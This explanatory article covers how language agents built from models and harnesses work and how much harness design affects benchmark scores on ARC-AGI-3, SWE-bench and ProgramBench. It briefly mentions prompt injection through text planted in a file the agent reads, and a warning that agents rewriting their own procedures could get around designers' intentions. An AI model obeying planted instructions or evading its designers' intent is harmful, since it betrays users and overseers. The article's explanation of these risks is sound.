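# Language agents built from prompts and tools: could they reach general intelligence, and are they safe?

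## What is a language agent, and how does it work?

A language agent is a program that calls a large language model repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web search or a command line, and feeds the results back so that the model can pursue a goal over many steps. The model is the same kind used in chatbots. The agent differs in the ordinary software around the model, which builds the prompts, runs the tools, keeps records between calls and decides when to stop. Engineers now call this software the harness. Older texts call it a scaffold, a term that AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, explains by comparing the software to the structures around a building.

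Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are prominent language agents that read, edit and test software on a user's own computer. According to AISafety.info, some people expected early on that better scaffolds would quickly improve models' abilities, perhaps as far as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Some also thought this would be safer than simply building larger models, partly because much of an agent's reasoning would be in text that people can read.

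### The model on its own

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token is, written P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁), where a token is a word or part of a word. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao et al., 2023) gives the example of "I went to the", after which "market" and "beach" both get some probability. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

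The prompt is the text given to the model as input. It can hold an instruction, a question, a document, or a few worked examples of the task (few-shot prompting). The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call, including both input and output.

The model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into probabilities. Developers first set the weights by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of internet text. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards some attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded behaviour more likely. The weights normally stay fixed after training, including while an agent is working.

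A language model is stateless, so nothing carries over from one call to the next. A chatbot seems to recall the start of a conversation only because the software resends the earlier messages with each call. A model also cannot act by itself. If it writes "delete the old file", the file stays where it is until another program reads that text and deletes the file.

### The loop

The harness fills both gaps. The state, *s*, is everything the harness has stored so far: the user's request, the history of the run, notes, and files. Each pass through the loop has four steps.

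1. The harness arranges some or all of the state into a prompt, the context *c*(*s*), which must fit the context window.
2. The model produces an output, *a* ~ *p*(· | *c*(*s*)). The tilde means that *a* is a draw from the model's probabilities. Usually *a* contains some reasoning, which researchers call a thought, and a tool call, which is structured text naming a program and its inputs.
3. The harness runs that program and collects the result as text, the observation *o*.
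4. The harness adds both to the record, so that *s* becomes *s* + (*a*, *o*), and starts again. If *a* contains no tool call, the loop ends and the text goes to the user.

The weights behind *p* stay fixed from pass to pass, and only *s* changes. So an agent keeps whatever it learns during a run as stored text or changes to files, and that material affects the next step only if the harness puts it into *c*(*s*) or a tool call fetches it. In the simplest agents, *c*(*s*) is the whole history, and much of the engineering described below is an attempt to find a better *c*. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* shortens the definition to "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

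In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin shows what the text looks like in a working product. Codex begins each prompt with instructions and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in English and a set of parameters. The `shell` tool, for example, takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. Codex then adds messages about file permissions, the project's own instructions and the current folder, and finally the user's request. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model outputs a call to `shell` with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. Codex runs the command and appends the file's contents to the prompt. Because the file is now part of the prompt, text planted in it can pass for an instruction, which is called prompt injection.

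Because the model is stateless, Codex sends the entire growing list with every request. If each step adds *k* tokens, *n* steps send a total of *k* · *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. At 1,000 tokens a step, the last request in a hundred-step run contains 100,000 tokens, but the whole run sends about five million. OpenAI's servers avoid most of the repeated computation by reusing earlier work when the beginning of a prompt has not changed. Bolin explains that Codex therefore tries to add new messages at the end and leave old ones alone, even when a setting changes halfway through.

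### A failing test, step by step

*How the agent loop works*, Anthropic's documentation for the loop inside Claude Code, outlines a session that starts with the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file that handles logins. The run below follows that outline, with invented code and one invented mistake.

1. The first context holds the harness's instructions, the tool definitions and the request. The model writes "I'll run the tests to see what fails" and a call to the command-line tool with `npm test`. The harness runs the command and stores the output: three failures, one of them reading `token with an hour left: expected expired = false, got true`.
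2. With the failures now in its context, the model writes a call to read `auth.ts` and the file of tests. The harness pastes in both. One line turns out to matter: `return token.exp < Date.now()`.
3. The model writes "`exp` is in seconds and `Date.now()` is in milliseconds, so the units need converting". It calls the editing tool to change the line to `return token.exp < Date.now() * 1000` and calls for the tests again. The diagnosis is right and the arithmetic is backwards. All three tests still fail.
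4. The bad edit and the unchanged result are both in the context for the next call. The model writes "Multiplying widens the gap; dividing by 1000 turns milliseconds into seconds", changes the line to `return token.exp < Date.now() / 1000`, and calls for the tests once more. All three pass.
5. The model writes "The expiry check compared seconds with milliseconds. I fixed it and all three tests pass". There is no tool call in this output, so the harness stops.

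The agent corrected its mistake because the prompt now included the test failure. The model itself did not change between the third step and the fourth. The correction depended on a test suite that gave clear, accurate results within seconds, which many tasks lack.

The loop ends when the model writes something without a tool call, whether or not the work is done. If the model had written its last sentence after the third step, a basic harness would have passed it on to the user with the bug still in place. A developer can add a check at that point, or cap the number of steps or the money spent, but Anthropic sets neither cap by default.

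### Thoughts and tools

This loop took shape over about a year. Its first component was chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues described in 2022. The prompt includes worked examples that spell out their intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. Each step becomes input for the tokens that follow, so the model can use its earlier work in later steps. But it receives no outside information as it reasons, so if it writes a false fact early on, the later steps build on that error.

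In October 2022, Yao, Zhao and colleagues combined this written reasoning with actions in *ReAct*. They enlarged the agent's set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all of language. Actions from *A* affect the environment and return an observation. A thought is an action from *L*. It returns no observation and only extends the context from *c* to (*c*, thought). For questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia articles, they gave the model three actions: search for an article, which returned its first five sentences; look up a phrase within it; and finish with an answer. The prompt contained six examples written by people, each a chain of thoughts, actions and observations.

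Access to outside information kept the model from inventing facts but introduced new kinds of failure. Yao and colleagues sorted a sample of wrong answers by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought alone and none of those with ReAct. Reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought, and included a new kind in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed searches that returned nothing useful.

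*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments that varied the contents of prompts on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game about household chores. Performance came mostly from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. Even trivial changes, such as swapping in synonyms, hurt performance. This is a serious problem for the original explanation of ReAct's results, but less so for the loop itself, since current agents run the same cycle without relying on near-copies of the task in the prompt.

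ReAct taught tool use through examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead trained the model to use tools, representing each tool call as text inside a sentence. For example, in a passage saying that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, the model writes `Calculator(400 / 1400)`. Generation pauses while the calculator runs, the program inserts 0.29, and the model then writes "29%".

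In Toolformer, the model itself proposed tool calls at many points in ordinary text, a program ran them all, and a filter kept the ones that helped the model predict the words that followed. No person labelled where the calls belonged. Let L⁺ be the model's prediction error on those words when it has the call and its result, and let L⁻ be the lower of its errors with no call and with a call but no result. The filter kept a call if L⁻ − L⁺ was at least some threshold. Schick and colleagues then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls in it. They allowed at most one call per input, partly to keep the model from calling tools endlessly, so Toolformer was not yet an agent. It did establish that a model could learn when to use a tool from little more than a handful of demonstrations.

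### Criticism, memory and plans

Once a program can call a model repeatedly, it can use the output of one call as input to another, and most of the other parts of an agent are built on this. Self-criticism is the simplest example. The harness sends the model a question Q and gets an answer A. It then sends Q and A with a request for criticism and gets C. Finally, it sends Q, A and C and asks for a better answer. All three calls use the same model, with different input text. Sumers and colleagues write the sequence as Q → QA → QAC → QACA.

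Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, extended this to repeated attempts at a whole task. An actor, built on ReAct, tries the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, the model writes a note, in a separate call, on what went wrong and what to do differently. The environment then resets, and the actor tries again with the note in its prompt. The evaluator can be very crude. One version for AlfWorld triggered a note when the same action had produced the same response more than three times in a row, or when the attempt had exceeded thirty actions. The harness kept only the last three notes because room in the prompt was limited. With this set-up, the agent finished 130 of 134 AlfWorld tasks over a series of retries.

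Shinn and colleagues call this "verbal" reinforcement learning, and the comparison is partly fair. As in ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback changes later behaviour, but the change is stored as a few sentences of English. This takes little compute, and people can read the sentences. However, the lessons are narrow. In AlfWorld, the notes came from earlier tries at the same task in the same rooms, and a note about which drawer holds the spatula doesn't help in a different kitchen.

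A few notes fit in any prompt. Thousands do not, so an agent that runs for long needs a way to pick. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes a small simulated town with 25 characters, each one a language agent that keeps a diary of everything it observes. Before a character acts, the harness scores every diary entry and puts the best ones into the prompt. The score is a sum of three parts:

- Recency starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.995 for every game hour since the entry was last retrieved.
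- Importance is a number from 1 to 10 that the model itself supplies when the entry is new. Cleaning up a room got a 2, and asking one's crush out on a date got an 8.
- Relevance measures closeness to the present situation. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

The harness then rescales each part to run from 0 to 1, using (*x* − lowest)/(highest − lowest), and adds them with equal weight. Suppose a café owner in the town is about to decorate for a party, and her diary has three entries, with invented figures:

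| Diary entry | Hours since retrieval | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 | 2 | 0.20 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 = 1.00 |
| She planned the party with Maria | 24 | 0.887 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.72 + 0.50 + 1.00 = 2.22 |
| She went through a break-up | 100 | 0.606 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.25 = 1.25 |

The talk with Maria scores highest by a wide margin, and the refrigerator scores lowest despite being the most recent. The formula can produce arbitrary results. Recency decays slowly: it is multiplied by 0.995 each hour, so it takes about 138 hours to halve. But the recency scores are then rescaled so that the newest entry always gets 1 and the oldest always gets 0, even if they are only minutes apart.

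Retrieval alone produced shallow behaviour. When a user asked one character, Klaus, whom he would most like to spend an hour with, he named the neighbour he ran into most often, though they had never had a real conversation. *Generative Agents* therefore added reflection. Whenever the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the harness prompted the model to draw broader conclusions and added them to the diary. Once the diary recorded that Klaus cared about research, he chose Maria, who did too.

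Plans work the same way. Auto-GPT, an open-source program that drew great attention in 2023, asked the model to break a goal into subgoals and then worked through them in a loop like ReAct's. Coding agents now keep the plan as an explicit list. Codex gives the model a tool named `update_plan`, and Claude Code has a to-do list whose items are pending, in progress or completed. Updating the list does no work on the user's project, but it keeps the plan in later prompts, where a goal from two hundred steps ago might otherwise be buried under tool output.

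### Skills

Besides notes and plans, which are text for the model to read, an agent can accumulate programs. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that did this while playing Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft better tools from them. Voyager played by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write code that controlled the player. It first prompted GPT-4 to propose the next task based on the player's belongings, surroundings and past failures, with instructions to seek variety and avoid anything too hard. It then prompted GPT-4 to write code for the task. The harness ran the code and returned the game's messages and any errors.

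Voyager learned a lot from those errors. Once, the model wrote code to craft an "acacia axe". The program reported that no such item existed, and in the next round the model wrote code for a wooden axe made from acacia planks. A separate GPT-4 call acted as a critic, judging from the player's state whether the task was complete and suggesting a fix if it wasn't. After four failed rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

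When the critic approved a program, the harness saved it in a library with a short description. For each new task, the harness added to the prompt the five programs whose descriptions were closest in meaning to the task, so later programs could call earlier ones. Wang and colleagues say that Auto-GPT lacked this library, the critic and the self-chosen tasks. GPT-4's weights never changed. Voyager had an easier job than a human player in one respect, because it received the game's state as text and acted through ready-made commands, so it didn't have to interpret the screen.

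Today's coding agents have a looser version of the library. A skill is a text file of instructions, sometimes with other files attached, that begins with a name and a description. The example in Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, `verify-frontend-change`, is for checking changes to what users see on screen. At the start of a session, the prompt contains only the skills' descriptions. The full instructions enter the context when the model calls the skill, so a user can install many skills without filling much of the context.

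### Long runs in a limited window

Loading information late matters because the context window has a fixed size, and because models get worse at recalling what is in a prompt as it grows, a problem engineers call context rot. Anthropic attributes context rot partly to the models' architecture, in which each token can relate to every other, giving *n*² pairs for *n* tokens, and partly to training on mostly short texts. The decline is gradual and differs between models, but it is a reason to be selective about what goes into even a very large window.

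Compaction is the usual remedy for a long history. When the prompt nears the limit, the harness asks the model to summarise the run so far and starts a fresh context from the summary. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions and unsolved bugs and drop repetitive tool output, and the new context also includes the five files the agent opened most recently. Compaction always loses some information. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file named CLAUDE.md. Codex also compacts automatically, but its replacement history includes an encrypted item that the user can't read.

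Notes on disk are more durable, because an agent that loses its whole context can read them and continue. Anthropic gives the example of Claude playing a Pokémon game for hours. It kept maps of places it had explored and running tallies, such as how many levels a creature had gained over the last 1,234 steps, and read these notes again after each context reset.

An agent can also start subagents, which are separate runs that handle part of its task. In the notation above, a subagent is a tool call whose tool is another copy of the loop. It normally starts with an empty history and its own instructions, and only its final message comes back as the observation. A subagent might use tens of thousands of tokens looking for the cause of a bug and return a summary of one or two thousand, which keeps the main agent's context small. But the main agent gets only the summary, so if the subagent overlooked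 something, nothing in the main context will reveal it.

The products of 2025 and 2026 combine these devices. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists coding agents such as Devin, Claude Code and Codex, general-purpose agents such as Manus, which carries out jobs from research to data analysis, and open platforms such as OpenClaw, on which people build their own agents. The survey defines an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, of model and harness, in which the harness presents observations, manages context, runs the control loop, carries out actions, stores state, and checks and governs the whole. The loop has hardly changed since Auto-GPT, but the checking, the storage and above all the models are far better.

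### An order for the parts

Language agents have many components, which go by many names, so a common vocabulary helps. The most widely used one comes from CoALA, a framework by Sumers and colleagues. They borrowed it from cognitive architectures, an older line of AI research that tried to build minds out of explicit rules. Soar, a leading example, repeatedly chose among competing rules of the form "if this holds, do that", and it stored facts, experiences and the rules themselves separately. People had to write many rules for such systems, which worked only in situations that logic could describe. CoALA proposes keeping the architecture but replacing the hand-written rules with a language model.

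| Part in CoALA | What it covers | Where it appears in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Information for the current decision | The material from which the harness builds the next prompt |
| Episodic memory | Records of past experience | Saved transcripts of earlier sessions |
| Semantic memory | Knowledge about the world and the agent itself | Notes about the project and the user |
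| Procedural memory | Knowledge of how to do things | The model's weights, the harness's code, skill files |
| Internal actions | Reasoning, retrieval from memory, writing to memory | Thoughts, loading a skill, saving a note |
| External actions | Anything that touches the environment | Commands, file edits, web searches, messages to people or other agents |

A decision cycle connects the parts. In each cycle, the agent proposes one or more actions, evaluates them, selects one, and carries it out. Some systems have few of these parts. ReAct has no long-term memory, and it proposes a single action each time and takes it. Voyager adds procedural memory, and the characters of *Generative Agents* have episodic and semantic memory.

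The distinctions between the types of memory are less firm than the table suggests. *Reflexion* describes its store of written lessons as episodic memory, while *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA) classifies the same lessons as semantic memory, even though Shunyu Yao is an author of both papers. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) makes the related criticism that CoALA distinguishes facts from experiences but gives no separate rules for keeping them. A fact about how well a training method works should be kept until better evidence replaces it. The memory of a user's correction yesterday should fade unless it becomes a habit. An agent that treats the two alike will tend to keep stale incidents or discard sound facts, which is a practical defect in an agent meant to run for months.

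Procedural memory matters most for what follows because it includes both the model's weights and the agent's code. In CoALA, learning means writing to any long-term memory, whether by saving a note, adding a skill or changing the weights through reinforcement learning. These methods differ greatly in the resources they require, and they carry different risks. Sumers and colleagues warn that an agent that rewrites its own procedures can easily introduce bugs or get around what its designers intended. In 2023, they knew of no agent that revised its own way of learning or deciding.

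Material also moves from one store to another as models improve. Guo and colleagues describe a trend of developers training models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, which earlier harnesses had to prompt them to do. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models with no measurable loss on its coding tests. One deleted rule was to write no comments in code by default. Older models needed this blunt rule because their comments were so often wrong. The replacement is only that new code should match the code around it.

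## How much of an agent's ability comes from the harness rather than the model?

In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on a test with one harness and 99.9% on the same test with another. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100% in November. Each model's weights were the same in both runs, so the gaps come from the software around the model.

The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and their score depends on how few actions they need compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, gives models no code interpreter or web search by default. The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember.

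ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for two harnesses at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The standard harness, which is the same for every model, lets the model write notes and carry them from turn to turn. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it keeps the model's reasoning between turns, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compacts long histories.

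| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
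| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

ARC Prize doesn't average over repeated runs, so small differences in score mean little, but some of the differences are large. The score depends heavily on reasoning effort with the standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every setting.

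### What the two settings do

OpenAI had run into the same problem two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that staff looked through the games and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each move. On the next turn the model had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to figure out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. In the notation of the previous section, the context *c*(*s*) left out nearly all of the thoughts and, eventually, the early observations too.

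OpenAI changed both things by keeping the reasoning in the conversation and replacing the deletion of old messages with compaction, so that a summary of the early game survived. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The token saving makes sense, because a model whose context already describes how a game works doesn't have to work it out again before every move. This is probably also why reasoning effort matters so little in Astra's adapter runs.

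OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, and its products run them that way. The standard harness discards that reasoning, which the models have learned to rely on, so scores from it don't reliably show how they perform in Codex.

In its reply to OpenAI, ARC Prize defended a single setup without provider-specific settings as the fair way to compare models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions by deciding for itself what to write down. Astra did this quite well, inventing a shorthand in which `rotate=(49,18)` recorded the screen position of the control that rotates a mechanism. The standard score therefore partly measures how well a model takes notes, which is a real skill but a different one from solving the puzzles. ARC Prize now publishes both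 scores.

Scores for other models show how much the choice of harness can matter. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1% for both models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for that model, the record in July. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* then reported a near-perfect score for the same model in the company's open-source harness. That run presumably used the public games, since ARC Prize withholds the others, and a developer can tune a harness to games it has already seen. The 79% figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The figure beside it comes from ARC Prize's *Results* and is evidently for a run with an adapter.

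| Model | Standard harness | Harness with more memory or tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% (public games: 13.3%) | Public games: 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 99.95% (Strands Agents' own test) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

On ARC-AGI-3, Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points with the standard harness but trails it slightly with the adapter, so their ranking depends on the harness.

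It would be a mistake to conclude that the harness does most of the work, however. When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two harnesses. TNW admits to having done so itself and gives the like-for-like figures, 7.8% and 62.7%. That is a gain of 55 points from a better model in under two months, compared with 37 points from a better harness. Nor did the better harness rescue the weaker model, since Sol reached only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction. (ARC Prize, for its part, doesn't regard even the 99.9% as proof of AGI.)

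### Coding agents

The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ mainly in memory. Coding harnesses also differ in their tools, their error messages, how they check the model's work and when they let it stop. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that for long tasks and models of similar strength, these choices often affect the score more than the choice of model does.

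Some of the evidence that the harness matters comes from public leaderboards. In SWE-bench Pro, agents have to fix real faults in software projects. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of them in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. That 9.5-point difference is larger than the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standardised harness. Adding more software to the harness isn't always better, though. The web company Vercel cut one of its agents from fifteen tools to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%.

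Leaderboard comparisons are messy, because different teams built the harnesses with different budgets. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran an experiment of their own, with three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software faults. The minimal harness had no compression of the history, no retries and no checks. The improved one added a compressed context, simpler tool descriptions and retries after a failed tool call. The full one also checked each step, looked out for repeated actions and could roll back to an earlier state. The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs:

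| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness's average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Let *B*(*M*, *H*) be the score of model *M* in harness *H*. The variance of the nine scores, a measure of how spread out they are, splits exactly into three parts:

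Var(*B*) = Var_M[E_H *B*] + Var_H[E_M *B*] + interaction

The model's part is the variance of the three averages in the last column, and the harness's part is the variance of the three averages in the bottom row. The remainder is the interaction, which arises because a given harness helps some models more than others. The total variance of these nine scores is about 19.0 squared percentage points. The harness accounts for 16.7 of that (roughly 88%), the model for 0.6 (roughly 3%) and the interaction for 1.8 (roughly 9%).

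The 88% depends on which models and harnesses were tested. Zhang and colleagues deliberately picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, and three harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate. If they had included a model from two years earlier, the model's share would have been much larger. The experiment does show that the harness can matter more than the choice among similar models. Most buyers face that choice, and Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to that situation.

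They also count six rank reversals among the nine possible comparisons, which is less convincing than it sounds. In the improved harness, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by only half a percentage point, or one success in 200 attempts.

The effects of the harness and the model are closer in size when the comparison covers a wider range of models. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst harnesses for one fixed model were 19.4 points apart, and the best and worst Claude models in one fixed harness were 22.8 points apart.

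### When a better model needs less help

Hu and colleagues tested whether a harness contributes less as the model inside it improves. They ran ten open-weight models (five Qwen and five DeepSeek) in two harnesses on three kinds of task, for a total of 60 configurations. The harnesses were mini-SWE-agent, which offers little more than a command line, and OpenCode, a full product with many tools.

On SWE-bench Pro, the gains mostly shrank as the models got stronger. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among DeepSeek's models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones a good deal, and made almost no difference to the strongest, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. An elaborate harness apparently adds little when a model is too weak to use it or strong enough to manage without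 it.

The opposite happened on the more open-ended tasks. ProgramBench asks an agent to write a whole program from scratch that behaves like an existing one, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. Only the newest models consistently did better on it in OpenCode. GitTaskBench, a set of varied jobs that involve using existing code, showed a similar turning point within each model family.

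Hu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Repairing a fault follows a fairly fixed routine and usually touches a few files, whereas writing a program takes much more organising. Developers may also have trained their models on that routine, because fault repair has been a popular benchmark for years. If the second reason is right, the gains from the harness are shrinking partly because models have learned in training what the harness used to provide. One limitation is that they ran every model with extended reasoning switched off, which isn't how people use the strongest models.

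### Which parts help

Hu and colleagues started from mini-SWE-agent and added one component at a time to find out which parts of a harness matter. They tested each version on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with the strongest model from each family.

| Component added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents specialised for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
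| To-do list | small gain | small gain |
| Skills loaded on demand | gain | larger gain |
| General software-engineering subagents | loss | loss |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Both general and specialised subagents led to many more tool calls, but only the specialised ones raised scores. The general subagents had roles such as "architecture design" and "test generation", much like the departments of a software company. The specialised ones had the narrower jobs of studying how the original program behaves, comparing the new program with it, and reviewing the result before submission.

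The harness components helped because the models were bad at judging how much to investigate. In one task, the bare agent ran the original program 133 times without covering its main functions, and the version it wrote passed 25% of the tests. With all the components added, the agent ran the original 43 times and its version passed 68%. In another task, the bare agent ran the original only three times before it started writing. With the fuller harness, it ran the original 45 times first, and the share of tests passed rose from 62% to 75%.

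Compression hurt performance on ProgramBench, while compaction helped on ARC-AGI-3, probably because the harnesses had handled old messages differently. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness had been deleting them, so a summary was an improvement. On ProgramBench, compression replaced the full history. Qwen3.7-Max's requests in mini-SWE-agent averaged under 40,000 tokens, which current models can handle easily, so compression discarded details of the requirements for little benefit beyond lower cost. With compression, Qwen3.7-Max also stopped after an average of 62 steps instead of 104, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro after 54 instead of 142.

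With all its components enabled, the home-made harness scored within about two points of Claude Code on the same tasks, so a few well-chosen parts provided most of the benefit of a commercial product.

### Solving more tasks, or the same tasks more often

Programs can now search for better harnesses without a person designing each change. In Meta-Harness, one such method, a coding agent reads the code of earlier harnesses along with their scores and the records of their runs. It looks for the causes of failure and writes a revised harness, which the program tests and adds to the collection. The weights of the model inside the harness never change. The search tries to find

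max_H *J*(*M*, *H*)

where *J* is the average score of a fixed model *M* across the tasks. Such searches work even on strong models. Zhang and colleagues cite one, Agentic Harness Engineering, that raised GPT-5.4 from 69.7% to 77.0% on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

An agent's average score can rise because it solves tasks it could never solve before, or because it succeeds more often at tasks it already solved sometimes. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two effects, calling the first expansion and the second elicitation.

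Their measure is pass@*k*, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. Suppose the agent makes *n* attempts at each of *N* tasks and succeeds *cᵢ* times at task *i*. Then

pass@*k* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [1 − C(*n* − *cᵢ*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, are all failures. Take a task that an agent solves twice in 64 attempts. It counts for only 2/64, or 3%, in pass@1. In pass@32 it counts for 75%, and in pass@64 it counts in full. So pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, while pass@*k* for a large *k* shows how many tasks are within reach at all.

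Kim and colleagues ran Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 writing the revisions, and compared each optimised harness with the original and with a stronger model in the original harness. One test was LawBench, in which a model reads the facts of a criminal case and names the charges. The original harness put a selection of solved cases into the prompt, while the optimised one built a memory from the solved cases and looked up the relevant parts for each new case. The smaller model had 20 billion parameters and the larger had 120 billion.

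| System | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, original harness | 18.86% | 53% |
| Small model, optimised harness | 44.00% | 56% |
| Large model, original harness | 27.95% | 60% |

With a single attempt, the small model in the optimised harness scored 16 points higher than a model six times its size. The lead disappeared at 11 attempts, and at 64 the small model was 4 points behind. With more attempts, the small model's gain over its own score in the original harness also shrank, from 25 points at one attempt to 3.

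Kim and colleagues then traced where the 25-point improvement came from. In the original harness, the small model had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once in 64 attempts. In the optimised harness, it solved 49 of those again, failed the other 4 and solved 7 new ones. The 49 cases it could already solve accounted for 21.02 of the 25.14 points, so most of the improvement came from eliciting ability the model already had.

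The deficit at 64 attempts is weaker evidence than the reversal suggests, because it is only four cases. The original harness also put a new selection of solved cases in the prompt for each attempt, so some of its rare successes may have come from a lucky selection. But the pattern recurred when Kim and colleagues repeated the whole search three times. With each of the three optimised harnesses, the small model did worse than the large one at 64 attempts across the text-classification tests, which included LawBench.

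Their results were different on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The harness handles the searching. One question asked who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness made one search and then asked the model for a second query, but the model only restated the question. In 128 attempts, this harness never retrieved the article on the producer, George Litto, and the model reported that the articles didn't mention a producer. The optimised harness had the model search for the name that the first search had turned up. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

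This is clearly expansion, since no number of retries with the original harness had produced the answer. The model could already use the article but had never received it. On LawBench, by contrast, the harness could only rearrange material it already had. A harness most clearly extends what an agent can do when the agent needs something from outside the model and a better action will fetch it.

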